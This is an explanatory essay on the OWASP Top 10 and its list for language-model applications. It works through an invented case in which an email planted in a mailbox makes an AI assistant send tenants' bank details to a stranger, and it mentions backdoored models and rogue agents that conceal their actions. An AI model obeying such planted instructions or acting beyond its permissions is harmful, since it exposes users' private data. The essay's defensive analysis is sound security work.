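# The OWASP Top 10 and its adaptation for language-model applications

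## How the OWASP Top 10 for web applications is made

The OWASP Top 10 is a ranked list of the ten most critical security risks in web applications. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that relies mostly on volunteers, has published eight editions, in 2003, 2004, 2007, 2010, 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. The list's main purpose is to make developers and managers aware of common dangers, though companies and public bodies have also used it as a standard. Since 2023 OWASP has published a second list in the same format for applications built on large language models.

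### Origins and use

Mark Curphey announced OWASP on a security mailing list on 24 September 2001, in a message that OWASP keeps on its archived wiki. A subscriber had proposed a standard way of testing web applications, and Curphey widened the plan to cover design and deployment and to include a standard set of attack categories. The "W" originally stood for "Web"; the foundation later changed it to "Worldwide".

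The first list followed in January 2003. In *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*, Williams (2003) complained that organisations spent heavily on securing their networks but forgot the applications. An attack on a web application travels inside an ordinary web request, so a firewall lets it through. Jeff Williams, then chief executive of the security firm Aspect Security, led the list with his colleague Dave Wichers until 2017.

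The early editions were based on little evidence. Williams later described the 2003 list as "just anecdotal" in Contrast Security's *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*. According to OWASP's (2017) debrief of a summit that year, the 2004 edition had no data either, and the 2007 edition drew only on public vulnerability records.

Until 2010, OWASP ranked vulnerabilities by how often they occurred. Its *Top 10 2010-Release Notes* (2010) announced a ranking by estimated risk, which combines the likelihood of a successful attack with the damage it would do. As a result, injection took first place from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. OWASP (2010) rated cross-site scripting as very widespread but moderate in impact, and injection as less common but more severe. OWASP also dropped information leakage, which was extremely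 prevalent, because a leaked error message usually does little harm.

By then the list was being used in standards and contracts. Businesses that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and according to SC Magazine its original section 6.5 called for testing all web-facing applications against the OWASP Top 10. SecurityWeek reports that public bodies have used the list as an acceptance test in procurement contracts. The card standard's link to the list has since weakened. Requirement 6.2.4 in version 4.0.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) lists classes of attack in its own terms, beginning with injection, and does not name the OWASP Top 10.

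OWASP has never been comfortable with people using the Top 10 as a standard. Andrew van der Stock, one of the list's lead authors, told Pivot Point Security (2020) that it marks the places where a newcomer is "most likely to get mugged". OWASP calls the list "the bare minimum" for a coding or testing standard and recommends the longer Application Security Verification Standard, whose requirements a tester can check one by one.

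### Weaknesses and vulnerability records

The web list draws on two public catalogues. One is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which numbers types of flaw. For example, CWE-79 is cross-site scripting and CWE-89 is SQL injection. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains the CWE. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) defines the CWE as a community-developed list of software and hardware weaknesses "that can become vulnerabilities".

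The other catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), holds a record for each reported flaw in a specific product. A weakness relates to a vulnerability record roughly as a disease relates to one patient's diagnosis. The US National Vulnerability Database collects the CVE records, most of which carry the CWE number of the underlying weakness. An entry on the web list is a group of related weaknesses, so it is broader than either.

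### A worked example: SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. The 2010 edition of the list contains a simple example of how an attacker can abuse it. An application looks up a customer's account, and the developer has built the query by joining strings:

```
"SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE custID='" + id + "'"
```

The value of `id` comes from the web address that the user's browser sends. If it is `1042`, the database looks for the customer with that number and returns one account. An attacker edits the address and sends `' or '1'='1` instead. The joined text now reads:

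```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE custID='' or '1'='1'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the string that the developer opened, and the rest of the input becomes part of the command. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the database returns every customer's account.

The remedy is a parameterised query:

```
SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE custID = ?
```

The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the value separately, as a bind variable. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, so the attacker's text becomes a customer number that matches no customer.

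Where no such interface exists, OWASP advised escaping special characters, which means marking them so that the database reads them as plain text. It also recommended accepting only expected input, but warned that this is an incomplete defence because many applications need special characters. Parameterised queries are better than either because they remove the cause of the flaw by keeping data out of the command string, and developers can use them without having to predict new attacks.

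This is the best kind of web category, a root cause with a known remedy that tool makers can build in once for everybody. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), written from the viewpoint of professional security testers, says that with modern frameworks a developer almost has to make an extra effort to introduce SQL injection. Cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send requests the user never intended, also became less common. When OWASP (2017) dropped it from the list, van der Stock put its prevalence at nearly all applications in 2007 and under 5% ten years later, and credited frameworks that handle the problem by default.

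### The 2025 method

OWASP released a draft of the current edition in November 2025 (Underhill, *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*, 2025). *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (OWASP, 2025) explains how OWASP ranked the risks.

For the 2025 edition, OWASP first asked organisations that test software how many applications they had tested each year from 2021, and in how many of these each weakness had turned up at least once. Twelve named organisations and several anonymous ones sent data on more than 2.8 million applications, compared with about 114,000 for the 2017 edition. The data contained 589 different weakness types (CWEs), up from almost 400 for the 2021 edition and about 30 for the 2017 edition.

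Prevalence is the share of applications in which a weakness occurs. Each application counts once, whether it has 4 instances of the weakness or 4,000. Automated scanners list every instance separately, while a human tester tends to write a repeated flaw down once. If OWASP added up instances, scanner findings would far outnumber those from human testers.

OWASP then spent several months sorting weaknesses into categories. The final ten categories contain 248 CWEs, an average of 25 each, with a cap of 40 per category. MITRE's full dictionary had 968 CWEs at the time. OWASP has considered ranking ten single weaknesses instead but decided against it. Some weaknesses exist only in certain programming languages, so parts of such a list would be irrelevant to many readers, and testers often file the same common flaw under different CWE numbers.

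The other half of the risk estimate comes from CVE records. Most records have a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which includes separate figures for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much technical damage would follow. OWASP took about 175,000 records with a CWE number, averaged the two figures for each weakness, and assigned the averages to the weaknesses in its test data. The estimate therefore combines prevalence in the applications that contributors happened to test with severity averaged over publicly reported flaws in software of every kind.

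OWASP ranked twelve categories on this basis and used the data to fill eight of the ten places. It filled the other two from a survey of security and development practitioners.

| 2025 | Entry | What it covers | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken Access Control | Users reach data or functions that should be closed to them | 1 |
| 2 | Security Misconfiguration | Unsafe settings, such as default passwords left in place | 5 |
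| 3 | Software Supply Chain Failures | Compromised or outdated components, build systems and distribution channels | 6 (narrower) |
| 4 | Cryptographic Failures | Missing, weak or misused encryption | 2 |
| 5 | Injection | Untrusted data that an interpreter runs as a command | 3 |
| 6 | Insecure Design | Flaws in the plan of an application rather than its code | 4 |
| 7 | Authentication Failures | Faulty checks on who a user is | 7 |
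| 8 | Software or Data Integrity Failures | Code or data that an application trusts without verifying it | 8 |
| 9 | Security Logging & Alerting Failures | Attacks that leave no record or raise no alarm | 9 |
| 10 | Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions | Errors that leave a system in an unsafe state | New |

Ranking the categories by prevalence alone would give a different order. On average, 3.80% of the tested applications had a weakness from Cryptographic Failures, slightly more than the 3.73% for Broken Access Control, which ranks three places higher. Software Supply Chain Failures had the fewest occurrences in the data, but it had the highest average exploit and impact scores, and survey respondents voted for it overwhelmingly.

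The choice of what to count affects the ranking just as much. MITRE's annual list of 25 weaknesses is based on CVE records, and MITRE (2025) put cross-site scripting first again and SQL injection second. Both belong to OWASP's Injection category, which is only fifth on the web list. Muhammad, Poll and Vranken, in *Twenty Years of OWASP Top 10*, attribute the gap to OWASP counting affected applications while MITRE counts records, and to some flaws never getting a CVE record. They interpret injection as declining by OWASP's measure but not by MITRE's, so anyone who cites the web list as proof that injection is declining should say which measure they mean.

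### Root causes and overlap

OWASP prefers to name an entry after a root cause, such as "Cryptographic Failure", rather than a symptom, such as "Sensitive Data Exposure" or "Denial of Service". Naming the cause helps developers see what to repair, since knowing only that data leaked doesn't show them that encryption was missing. Earlier editions mixed the two kinds of name, as does the CWE catalogue.

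The authors also admit that ten categories this broad are bound to overlap. Unencrypted data is one example. The 2017 list had an entry called Sensitive Data Exposure, which included both storing sensitive information in clear text (CWE-312) and sending it in clear text (CWE-319). OWASP has since retired that name, which described a symptom rather than a cause. In Muhammad and colleagues' breakdown of the 2025 edition, clear-text transmission belongs to Cryptographic Failures and clear-text storage to Insecure Design. Either placement is defensible, but two testers who found the same mistake might well file it under different entries.

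### Criticisms and replies

The most serious weakness of the data, which OWASP concedes, is that contributors mostly report what they can test for automatically. Researchers must discover a kind of flaw, work out a test for it, and then build the test into tools, so years may pass before results appear in large numbers. Some risks may never show up in the data. OWASP expects logging failures always to be underrepresented, because a scanner cannot easily tell whether anybody would notice an attack.

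OWASP's survey only partly makes up for what the tools miss. It fills just two places in the list, and it measures what practitioners worry about, which may differ from what occurs. Still, relying on judgement has a respectable record. The 2007 edition included cross-site request forgery on its authors' judgement, without any data, when almost every application had the flaw.

Other critics find the list incomplete. Sane (2020), in *Is the OWASP Top 10 list comprehensive enough for writing secure code?*, compared the weaknesses in the 2017 edition with ten years of records in the National Vulnerability Database. The most frequent weakness in the database was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, while the top item on the OWASP list was injection. Sane concluded that the list was not comprehensive enough, but acknowledged that much of the mismatch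 arises because the database covers all software and the list covers only web applications. OWASP has warned readers since at least 2010 to look beyond the ten listed risks.

The complaint about breadth is harder to answer. NVISO points out that half of the categories now cover more than 30 CWEs, and testers find them less concrete than the old ones. Muhammad and colleagues also ask whether the shift from specific to generic entries is bad for awareness and action. Rosario Mastrogiacomo, quoted in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), welcomes the same shift as a move from cataloguing code flaws to addressing architecture. Both views have some merit, but the SQL example shows that broad categories make it harder to give developers specific instructions. A developer can follow "Use parameterised queries" today, but there is no comparable instruction for Insecure Design, which includes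 race conditions, misleading user interfaces and badly stored passwords.

Finally, many of the firms that supply the data sell security products. Contrast Security, Semgrep, Sonar and Veracode, all contributors in 2025, make tools that look for flaws of the kinds on the list. This led to a public dispute in 2017, when the first release candidate for that year's edition proposed an entry called Insufficient Attack Protection. The entry would have made failing to detect and block attacks a risk in itself. Williams had by then co-founded Contrast Security, which sold software for that purpose, and critics saw a conflict of interest. He replied that the call for data was open to anyone and that his companies gained far more from established entries, such as SQL injection. A staff member at OWASP (2017) had seen no breach of the rules. But Waratek, a competitor that stood to profit from the new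 entry, opposed it too. It argued that even the appearance of a conflict threatened OWASP's credibility and that lacking a product is not a vulnerability.

Williams and Wichers handed over to van der Stock in late May, and the June summit rejected the draft, as TechBeacon reported. Several features of the present method date from that summer. OWASP required the project to have at least two unrelated leaders and published the contributed data so that others could re-analyse it. In August OWASP (2017) decided that eight entries would come from data and two from a survey, and that developers must be able to deal with every entry without paying for tools. These rules make it difficult for one vendor to shape the list in its own favour. They have less effect on the data, which still depends on the weaknesses that each contributor's product looks for.

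## What was kept and what changed in the list for language-model applications

Steve Wilson wrote a first draft of the LLM list alone over one weekend in the spring of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means*. He was then chief product officer of Contrast Security, which Jeff Williams co-founded. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson says he had been collecting research on the security of language models and summarising it with ChatGPT. He gave the chatbot a few entries from the web list and asked for a draft about language models in a similar format, so the list had its format before it had most of its content. He sent the result to Williams without telling him that ChatGPT had written most of it, and Williams encouraged him.

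OWASP (2023) announced the project on 23 May, just after its board had approved it. Wilson argued that the web list was an outstanding resource for web developers but that language-model applications had their own requirements. A second draft, version 0.5, followed on 1 July. By then more than 370 people had joined, and OWASP (2023) reported that they had kept half of the entries in Wilson's draft and replaced the rest. OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on 1 August. Version 1.1, dated 16 October, did not change the ranking. According to OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023), Ads Dawson of the AI company Cohere led the work, which addressed 35 suggestions and added the first diagram showing where each risk arises in an application.

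### What an LLM application consists of

An LLM application is ordinary software that sends text to a large language model and uses what comes back. In an online shop's support assistant, for example, the model only generates text, and the shop's own code does everything else. When a customer asks about a late parcel, that code combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the new question. The model processes all of this as a single stretch of text, called its context window.

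The code usually adds documents too, such as the shop's returns policy. To find the right ones, many applications store each document with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its meaning, and fetch the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The assistant may also have tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The model writes a request for a tool, and the code runs the tool and adds the result to the context window. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses the word "extensions" for tools, skills and plugins. In an agent, the application calls the model repeatedly, feeds it earlier results, and lets it choose which tool to use next.

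### What carried over from the web list

The LLM list kept the format of the web list. Its ten entries are ranked by importance and numbered LLM01 to LLM10, and each has a description, examples, attack scenarios, mitigations and references. It also kept the audience of developers and security specialists. In version 1.1, OWASP (2023) wrote that the list "shares DNA" with other OWASP lists, and that its purpose was to work out what familiar vulnerabilities mean in applications that use a language model.

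Unlike the OWASP Top 10 for web applications, the first LLM list had no base of CWEs and no data on prevalence, exploitability or impact. Its contributors brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting.

John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that the group judged each threat by its sophistication and its relevance to the way people use language models. Prompt injection came first because it affects an application whatever model the developer chooses. Insecure plugin design ranked lower because it affects only applications with plugins. This is a sensible way to estimate how many applications a risk could reach, but it doesn't measure how often attackers succeed or how much damage they do.

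The group could hardly have done better in 2023, because developers had only just begun to build language-model applications and there was little data to count. The web list had also started without data. Sotiropoulos wanted to link the list for language-model applications to CVE records, but expected that the CVE system would have to change, since many attacks on language models consist of ordinary sentences.

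The 2025 edition of the LLM list still rested on judgement. When OWASP (2024) announced it on 19 November 2024, Wilson described a process of brainstorming, voting and feedback from practitioners. Incident data first entered the ranking in 2026, with a quarter of the weight, while an expert vote had the other three quarters (Lambros and Wilson, 2026, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*). The incident data does not measure prevalence in the web list's sense, because publicly reported incidents do not show how many applications contain a flaw. The 2026 ranking also does not use exploit and impact scores, so severity counts only to the extent that voters considered it when scoring each risk's importance.

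The 2026 edition links its entries to CWEs (OWASP, 2026), but the LLM group settled its categories first and matched CWEs to them afterwards, the reverse of the order used for the web list. The CWEs serve as a cross-reference and do not set the boundaries between entries.

### Entries and ranks in the three editions

| Entry (2026 name) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
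| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3, as Training Data Poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4, as Model Denial of Service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9, as Overreliance | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7, as System Prompt Leakage | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
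| Improper Output Handling | 2, as Insecure Output Handling | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | Partly in Excessive Agency | – |
| Model Theft | 10 | Partly in Unbounded Consumption | – |

Most of the changes in membership came with the 2025 edition. OWASP removed Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft. According to Pillar Security, a vendor, Excessive Agency now covers parts of the former, and Unbounded Consumption covers the concerns of the latter. Unbounded Consumption also widened the old denial-of-service entry to include unexpected bills, because the operator of an LLM application often pays for every request. In response to community requests, OWASP added the vector entry because retrieval had become common, and System Prompt Leakage because many developers had wrongly assumed that nobody could extract their instructions.

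The 2023 entry, Overreliance, concerned people and systems that depend on a model without oversight. The new name, Misinformation, refers to the false output itself. Given OWASP's preference for root causes over symptoms, this looks like a step backwards, since an organisation can correct its own overreliance but cannot simply make a model accurate. The new name can still be defended, because the 2026 definition, as given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, includes false information that influences an automated workflow or an agent's action, where there may be no person relying on the output.

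In 2026, OWASP renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by the security vendor Invicti, the entry now covers everything in the context window that the user does not see, including tool descriptions and retrieved policy texts. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of it. The wider scope makes practical sense, because a password in a tool description is no safer than one in the system prompt. It also increases the overlap with Sensitive Information Disclosure, which would cover the same password.

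Output handling has fallen furthest, from second place to fifth and then to tenth. The July 2023 draft by OWASP (2023) called it a type of prompt injection. Version 1.1 improved the definition by basing it on what the application fails to do with a model's output, whatever caused that output. The 2026 entry is broader, and according to Invicti it now covers terminals that execute control codes hidden in text and programs that automatically load links from a model's answer. Invicti attributes the fall to more urgent risks elsewhere on the list. Lambros and Wilson's analysis supports the fall out of the top five, but the exact rank deserves little weight because they could not statistically separate the last four entries.

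Excessive agency rose from eighth to sixth in 2025 and to third in 2026. It gained material from the plugin entry in 2025, and OWASP expanded it because developers were giving models more autonomy with less supervision. In Lambros and Wilson's analysis, it is the only entry whose rank clearly changed between 2025 and 2026.

The 2026 edition keeps all ten entries from 2025. The working group considered 20 candidates: those ten, six new ones, and four narrow risks that it folded into existing entries.

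### Which entries descend from web security

In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues systematically tried to trace each entry of the 2025 edition back to the closest class of web attack and to matching CWEs. They compared where the attacker's influence enters, how the system processes it, which security boundary it breaks, and what happens as a result. All ten entries except Misinformation received at least one CWE.

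That is weak evidence that the LLM list is almost entirely an offshoot of web security, because a search for the closest match will usually find one. In their introduction, Singh and colleagues place system-prompt leakage, embedding inference and excessive agency outside conventional web-security frameworks, although their mapping gives CWEs for all three. A harder test is whether web developers' existing remedies still work.

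Improper Output Handling is a familiar web weakness, except that a model wrote the text. If an application puts a model's answer into a web page unchecked, a script in the answer will run in the reader's browser, which is cross-site scripting. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to validate and encode its output, and refers them to the Application Security Verification Standard. Singh and colleagues likewise identify the weakness as CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping of output.

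Supply Chain also clearly comes from a web entry with nearly the same name. The OWASP draft of July 2023 included the example of a breach at OpenAI through a vulnerable third-party software package, which could have happened to any company. The mapping links the entry to code from untrusted sources (CWE-829) and downloads without an integrity check (CWE-494), and both also apply to downloaded models. Models are a new kind of component, however. A signature can show that a model file has not changed since its publisher released it, but a reviewer cannot check the model's weights for a hidden backdoor by reading them, as they could with source code.

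Unbounded Consumption is similar to these two. Resource exhaustion is an old weakness (CWE-400), and quotas still help, but limiting the number of requests does little when a single request can use a lot of compute.

Prompt injection is only partly inherited from the web list. It has the same cause as SQL injection, since in both cases a system treats someone's data as instructions, and Singh and colleagues map it to the CWEs for SQL injection and cross-site scripting. But the remedy of keeping commands and values separate, which works in a database, is missing because language models "do not segregate instructions and external data from each other", according to OWASP. The mapping also includes CWE-1427, which covers untrusted input in prompts, but that entry describes the LLM problem directly and so isn't evidence of a link to the web list.

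Excessive agency is partly covered by the old principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. One of the examples in OWASP's 2025 text is a tool that only needs to read a database but logs in with an account that can also change and delete records. A web developer would recognise the mistake and know how to correct it. The CWEs that Singh and colleagues chose, missing authorisation (CWE-862) and missing authentication (CWE-306), suit cases like this one but suit excessive autonomy less well. An application may be authorised to delete a user's files and still delete the wrong ones because the model misread an ambiguous request. This can happen without an attacker, and an authorisation check would allow the deletion.

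The two disclosure entries, which share CWE-200, also partly derive from the original list. Access control can stop an application from fetching documents that the user is not allowed to see, but it cannot remove a private detail that the model memorised during training.

The misinformation entry has no real predecessor on the web list. An application can give a false answer even when every component works as designed and nobody has crossed a security boundary, in which case the code has no flaw for a CWE to describe.

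For Data and Model Poisoning, Singh and colleagues propose CWE-345 and CWE-347, which cover failing to verify where data comes from and whether its signature is valid. These apply if someone tampers with a data set on its way to the developer. But OWASP lists Common Crawl, a vast collection of public web pages, as a source of training data, and anyone can publish a web page. A poisoned page may be exactly what its author wrote. The harm comes from what the model learns from the page, and web security has no established check for that.

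The match is weakest for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. CWE-203 and CWE-208 describe systems that leak secrets through small differences in their responses or timing. They are somewhat relevant to an attacker who reconstructs private text from embeddings, but not to one who plants a document for the search to retrieve, which the entry also covers. Ordinary access control can protect the vector store, but no classic web flaw corresponds to selecting a model's input by similarity of meaning.

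### The model as component and the model as actor

The 2026 edition of the LLM list is the first to state where its scope ends. Invicti reports that the list covers a model as a component inside an application. A model becomes an actor when it can call tools, keep memory between sessions, and affect other systems. OWASP covers actors in a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) explains that the project had already discussed excessive agency but needed to go deeper.

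Much of the agentic list overlaps with the list for language-model applications. Agent Goal Hijack, its first entry, is largely prompt injection described by its effect on an agent's goals. Tool Misuse and Identity & Privilege Abuse split up risks that fall under excessive agency, and Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities extends the older supply chain entry to components that an agent connects to while it runs. Unexpected Code Execution overlaps with the entry on output handling. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, in which a confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action, brings back much of what Overreliance covered in 2023.

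The remaining four relate more to how agents operate over time and with each other. Memory & Context Poisoning is false material that keeps influencing an agent long after the agent first encounters it. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication covers forged messages between agents, Cascading Failures covers errors that spread through automated systems, and Rogue Agents covers agents that conceal what they do or pursue their own aims. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present all ten as lessons from experience but name an incident for only six. Inter-agent communication and cascading failures are among the four without one.

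Voters ranked Persistent Memory Poisoning fourth among the 20 candidates for the 2026 edition, according to Lambros and Wilson, but the LLM list gives it no entry of its own and mentions it only as one form of prompt injection. The boundary helps to explain this, because memory that lasts between sessions falls on the actor's side, where the agentic list already had an entry for it.

Excessive agency does not fit the division so neatly, because a model without tools can take few actions. The main scenario in OWASP's 2025 text is an assistant that summarises a user's email through a tool that can also send messages. A malicious email causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. This assistant is already close to being an actor by the 2026 criteria. Excessive agency nevertheless remains on the component list, now in third place and with a cross-reference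 to the agentic list, so the assistant's developer would have to consult both.

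## How prompt injection, output handling and excessive agency work

In an invented example, Maria lets flats and has an email assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant summarises her new mail and answers routine enquiries, and it has tools to search her mailbox, open messages and send mail. A stranger emails her to ask about a flat. Further down, the email contains an instruction for any AI assistant to find the tenants' bank details and send them to another address. When Maria asks for a summary of her new mail, the assistant produces one and also sends the stranger the bank details.

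On the LLM list, prompt injection covers how a stranger's sentence changes what the model generates. Output handling covers what the application does with the generated text, and excessive agency covers what that text can cause through the application's tools.

### Prompt injection

To summarize Maria's new messages, the application puts the text of each one into the model's context window, alongside the developer's instructions and her request. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so the model may follow the one in the stranger's message. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't interact with the assistant and only has to write something it will later process.

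In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to write something else. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" because developers were joining their own text to a user's text, as in SQL injection. He hoped for a similar remedy, an interface that would accept instructions and data as separate parameters. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two, and that text in the data field could still override the instructions. In April 2023 Willison added that such an interface looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" given how language models were designed at the time.

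Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, worried about partial defences because if a protection against SQL injection worked 99% of the time, somebody would soon find an attack in the remaining 1%. If each malicious email had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers also have to retest their defences whenever they change models, since a new model may interpret the same prompt differently.

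In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, warns against comparing the two flaws. He had noticed that many people with web security experience assume they are alike, and he grants that they look alike. In his example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV that contains hidden text with an instruction to approve the candidate, so data works as an instruction.

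Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and has no separate treatment for data that a developer could switch on. Developers can mark outside text as data, scan it for attacks, or train a model to prioritise their instructions. David C recommends some of these measures because they make attacks harder, but he thinks prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely did.

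David C's argument is about remedies, so the comparison with SQL injection is still a good way to explain the attack. But a developer who expects a complete fix has little reason to limit what the assistant can do when the fix fails. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many unprotected websites, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

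He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges can manipulate. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')* traces the problem to the program forwarding a request without preserving where it came from, so that the program appears to be the source. In Maria's case, the mail server receives a request to send a message, with her assistant's valid credentials, and nothing in the request shows that a stranger was behind it. The two views of prompt injection are compatible, and Singh and colleagues class it with both injection and confused-deputy attacks.

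A programmer can usually fix a confused-deputy flaw by sending the requester's identity with the request and checking the requester's permissions. This is much harder with a language model, because everything in the context window can influence the output and nothing in the output shows which input it came from. David C therefore calls the model "inherently" confusable. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He warns that, in the worst case, prompt injection is equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools.

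He likes a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Maria's assistant could not then search her mailbox or send mail while processing the stranger's message. This would have protected the bank details, but it would also have kept the assistant from looking up the answer to an honest enquiry.

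Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, now holds much the same view. He told ReversingLabs in 2026 that when the first list came out, prompt injection had seemed, like SQL injection, to be something developers could largely avoid with enough care. He said that assumption proved false and that prompt injection is now commonly considered unavoidable. Models are getting better at resisting it, but in his view attackers are improving faster.

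### Output handling

In the example, the model's summary goes to Maria's browser, and its request to send mail goes to a tool. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* is about the checks an application should make before it passes the output to either.

Suppose that the stranger's message had instead caused the model to end its summary with a script. A careless application would insert the summary into Maria's mail page as it stood:

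```
<p>New enquiry about the flat. <script>...</script></p>
```

Her browser can't distinguish the script from the developer's code, so it runs the script with the same access as the rest of the page, which may include access to her other messages. This attack is called cross-site scripting. On an older website, the attacker might have put the script in a product review and waited for other customers to open the page.

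The remedy is output encoding, which replaces the characters that have a special meaning in a web page:

```
<p>New enquiry about the flat. &lt;script&gt;...&lt;/script&gt;</p>
```

The browser displays `&lt;` as a "less than" sign, so Maria sees some odd text and the script doesn't run. Encoding works just as well for a model's output as for a customer's review because, as the vendor Respan (2026) points out, browsers distinguish markup from text. The application doesn't need to detect an attack, because it encodes every summary, whether the script came from a stranger, a mistake by the model or a harmless programming newsletter.

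OWASP recommends parameterised queries for model output that goes to a database. For output shown on a web page, it recommends a strict Content Security Policy, which restricts the scripts and outside servers that the page can use. The policy matters because a browser may automatically load an image in the model's answer, and the image's address can carry private data to the server that hosts it. Before running a tool request, the application can check that the tool exists and, for an email, that the recipient's address is valid. It should never pass the model's output directly to a system shell, which runs typed commands.

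These checks would not have protected the bank details, because the stranger's address and the request to send a message there are both valid. The same problem occurs with databases. In one OWASP scenario, a chat feature turns users' requests into SQL, and a user asks it to delete every table. A parameterised query protects a command that a developer wrote in advance, but here the model writes the command, and the command to delete the tables is valid SQL.

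Encoding cannot detect a false summary either. The research group X-Labs demonstrated an email with hidden instructions that altered an AI-generated summary. Wilson, quoted by ReversingLabs, praised the demonstration for showing that this can happen without the recipient noticing. If Maria's assistant described the stranger's enquiry as an urgent request from her bank, the false summary would appear on her screen correctly encoded. This problem falls under the Misinformation entry.

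### Excessive agency

OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output from a language model cause damaging actions, whether prompt injection or something else made the model malfunction.

OWASP names three causes, and all three could be present in Maria's assistant:

- **Excessive functionality.** If Maria only wants summaries, the assistant needs to read mail. The developer chose a ready-made tool that can also send it.
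- **Excessive permissions.** The tool logs in with full rights to the mailbox, although reading requires fewer. It would be worse still if the tool used an administrator's account with access to every mailbox in the company.
- **Excessive autonomy.** The assistant sends messages without asking Maria.

OWASP's 2025 text describes a similar email assistant and gives a remedy for each cause. The developer can choose a tool that only reads mail, log in with read-only authorisation, or have the user review each draft and press "send". Either of the first two remedies prevents the message to the stranger from being sent. The third also works if Maria reads the draft before approving it.

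The first two remedies apply least privilege, and they work as well here as on the web because the mail server enforces them. A read-only login cannot send mail, whatever text the model generates. OWASP adds complete mediation, under which the receiving system checks every request against its security policy and never relies on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. Developers often break these rules because they are in a hurry. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), excessive agency usually comes from broad permissions that somebody granted for convenience during prototyping and never withdrew.

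Least privilege gives less protection when the task itself is risky. If Maria wants the assistant to answer enquiries, it must be able to send mail. The developer can restrict it to replying to the original sender, but that sender may be the attacker. The developer can also require human approval. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a fairly light burden at a desktop computer but a much heavier one through a voice interface. It also warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

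Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the emphasis on restriction. He told ReversingLabs that a system can repair itself only if it has enough agency, and that limiting its agency makes it less capable and less secure. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency", he said, as long as it is directed at the right thing. He agrees in principle that developers should contain the damage, but he expects the industry to respond by adding more and more gates and approval steps. He would rather detect failures quickly, find their causes and let the system adapt, because an agent's behaviour is new each time it runs and nobody can approve it in advance.

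Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and identity software, partly answers this in the same article. He argues that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic, and that an agent's credentials should give access only to what it needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. His argument is stronger for Maria's assistant, because a read-only login doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do, and fast feedback can't recall an email that has already been sent. Least privilege also allows self-repair, since an agent that repairs code can have write access to that code and nothing else. Maccherone's objection is stronger for open-ended work, where nobody can list the necessary permissions beforehand.

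### Designing the application around the model

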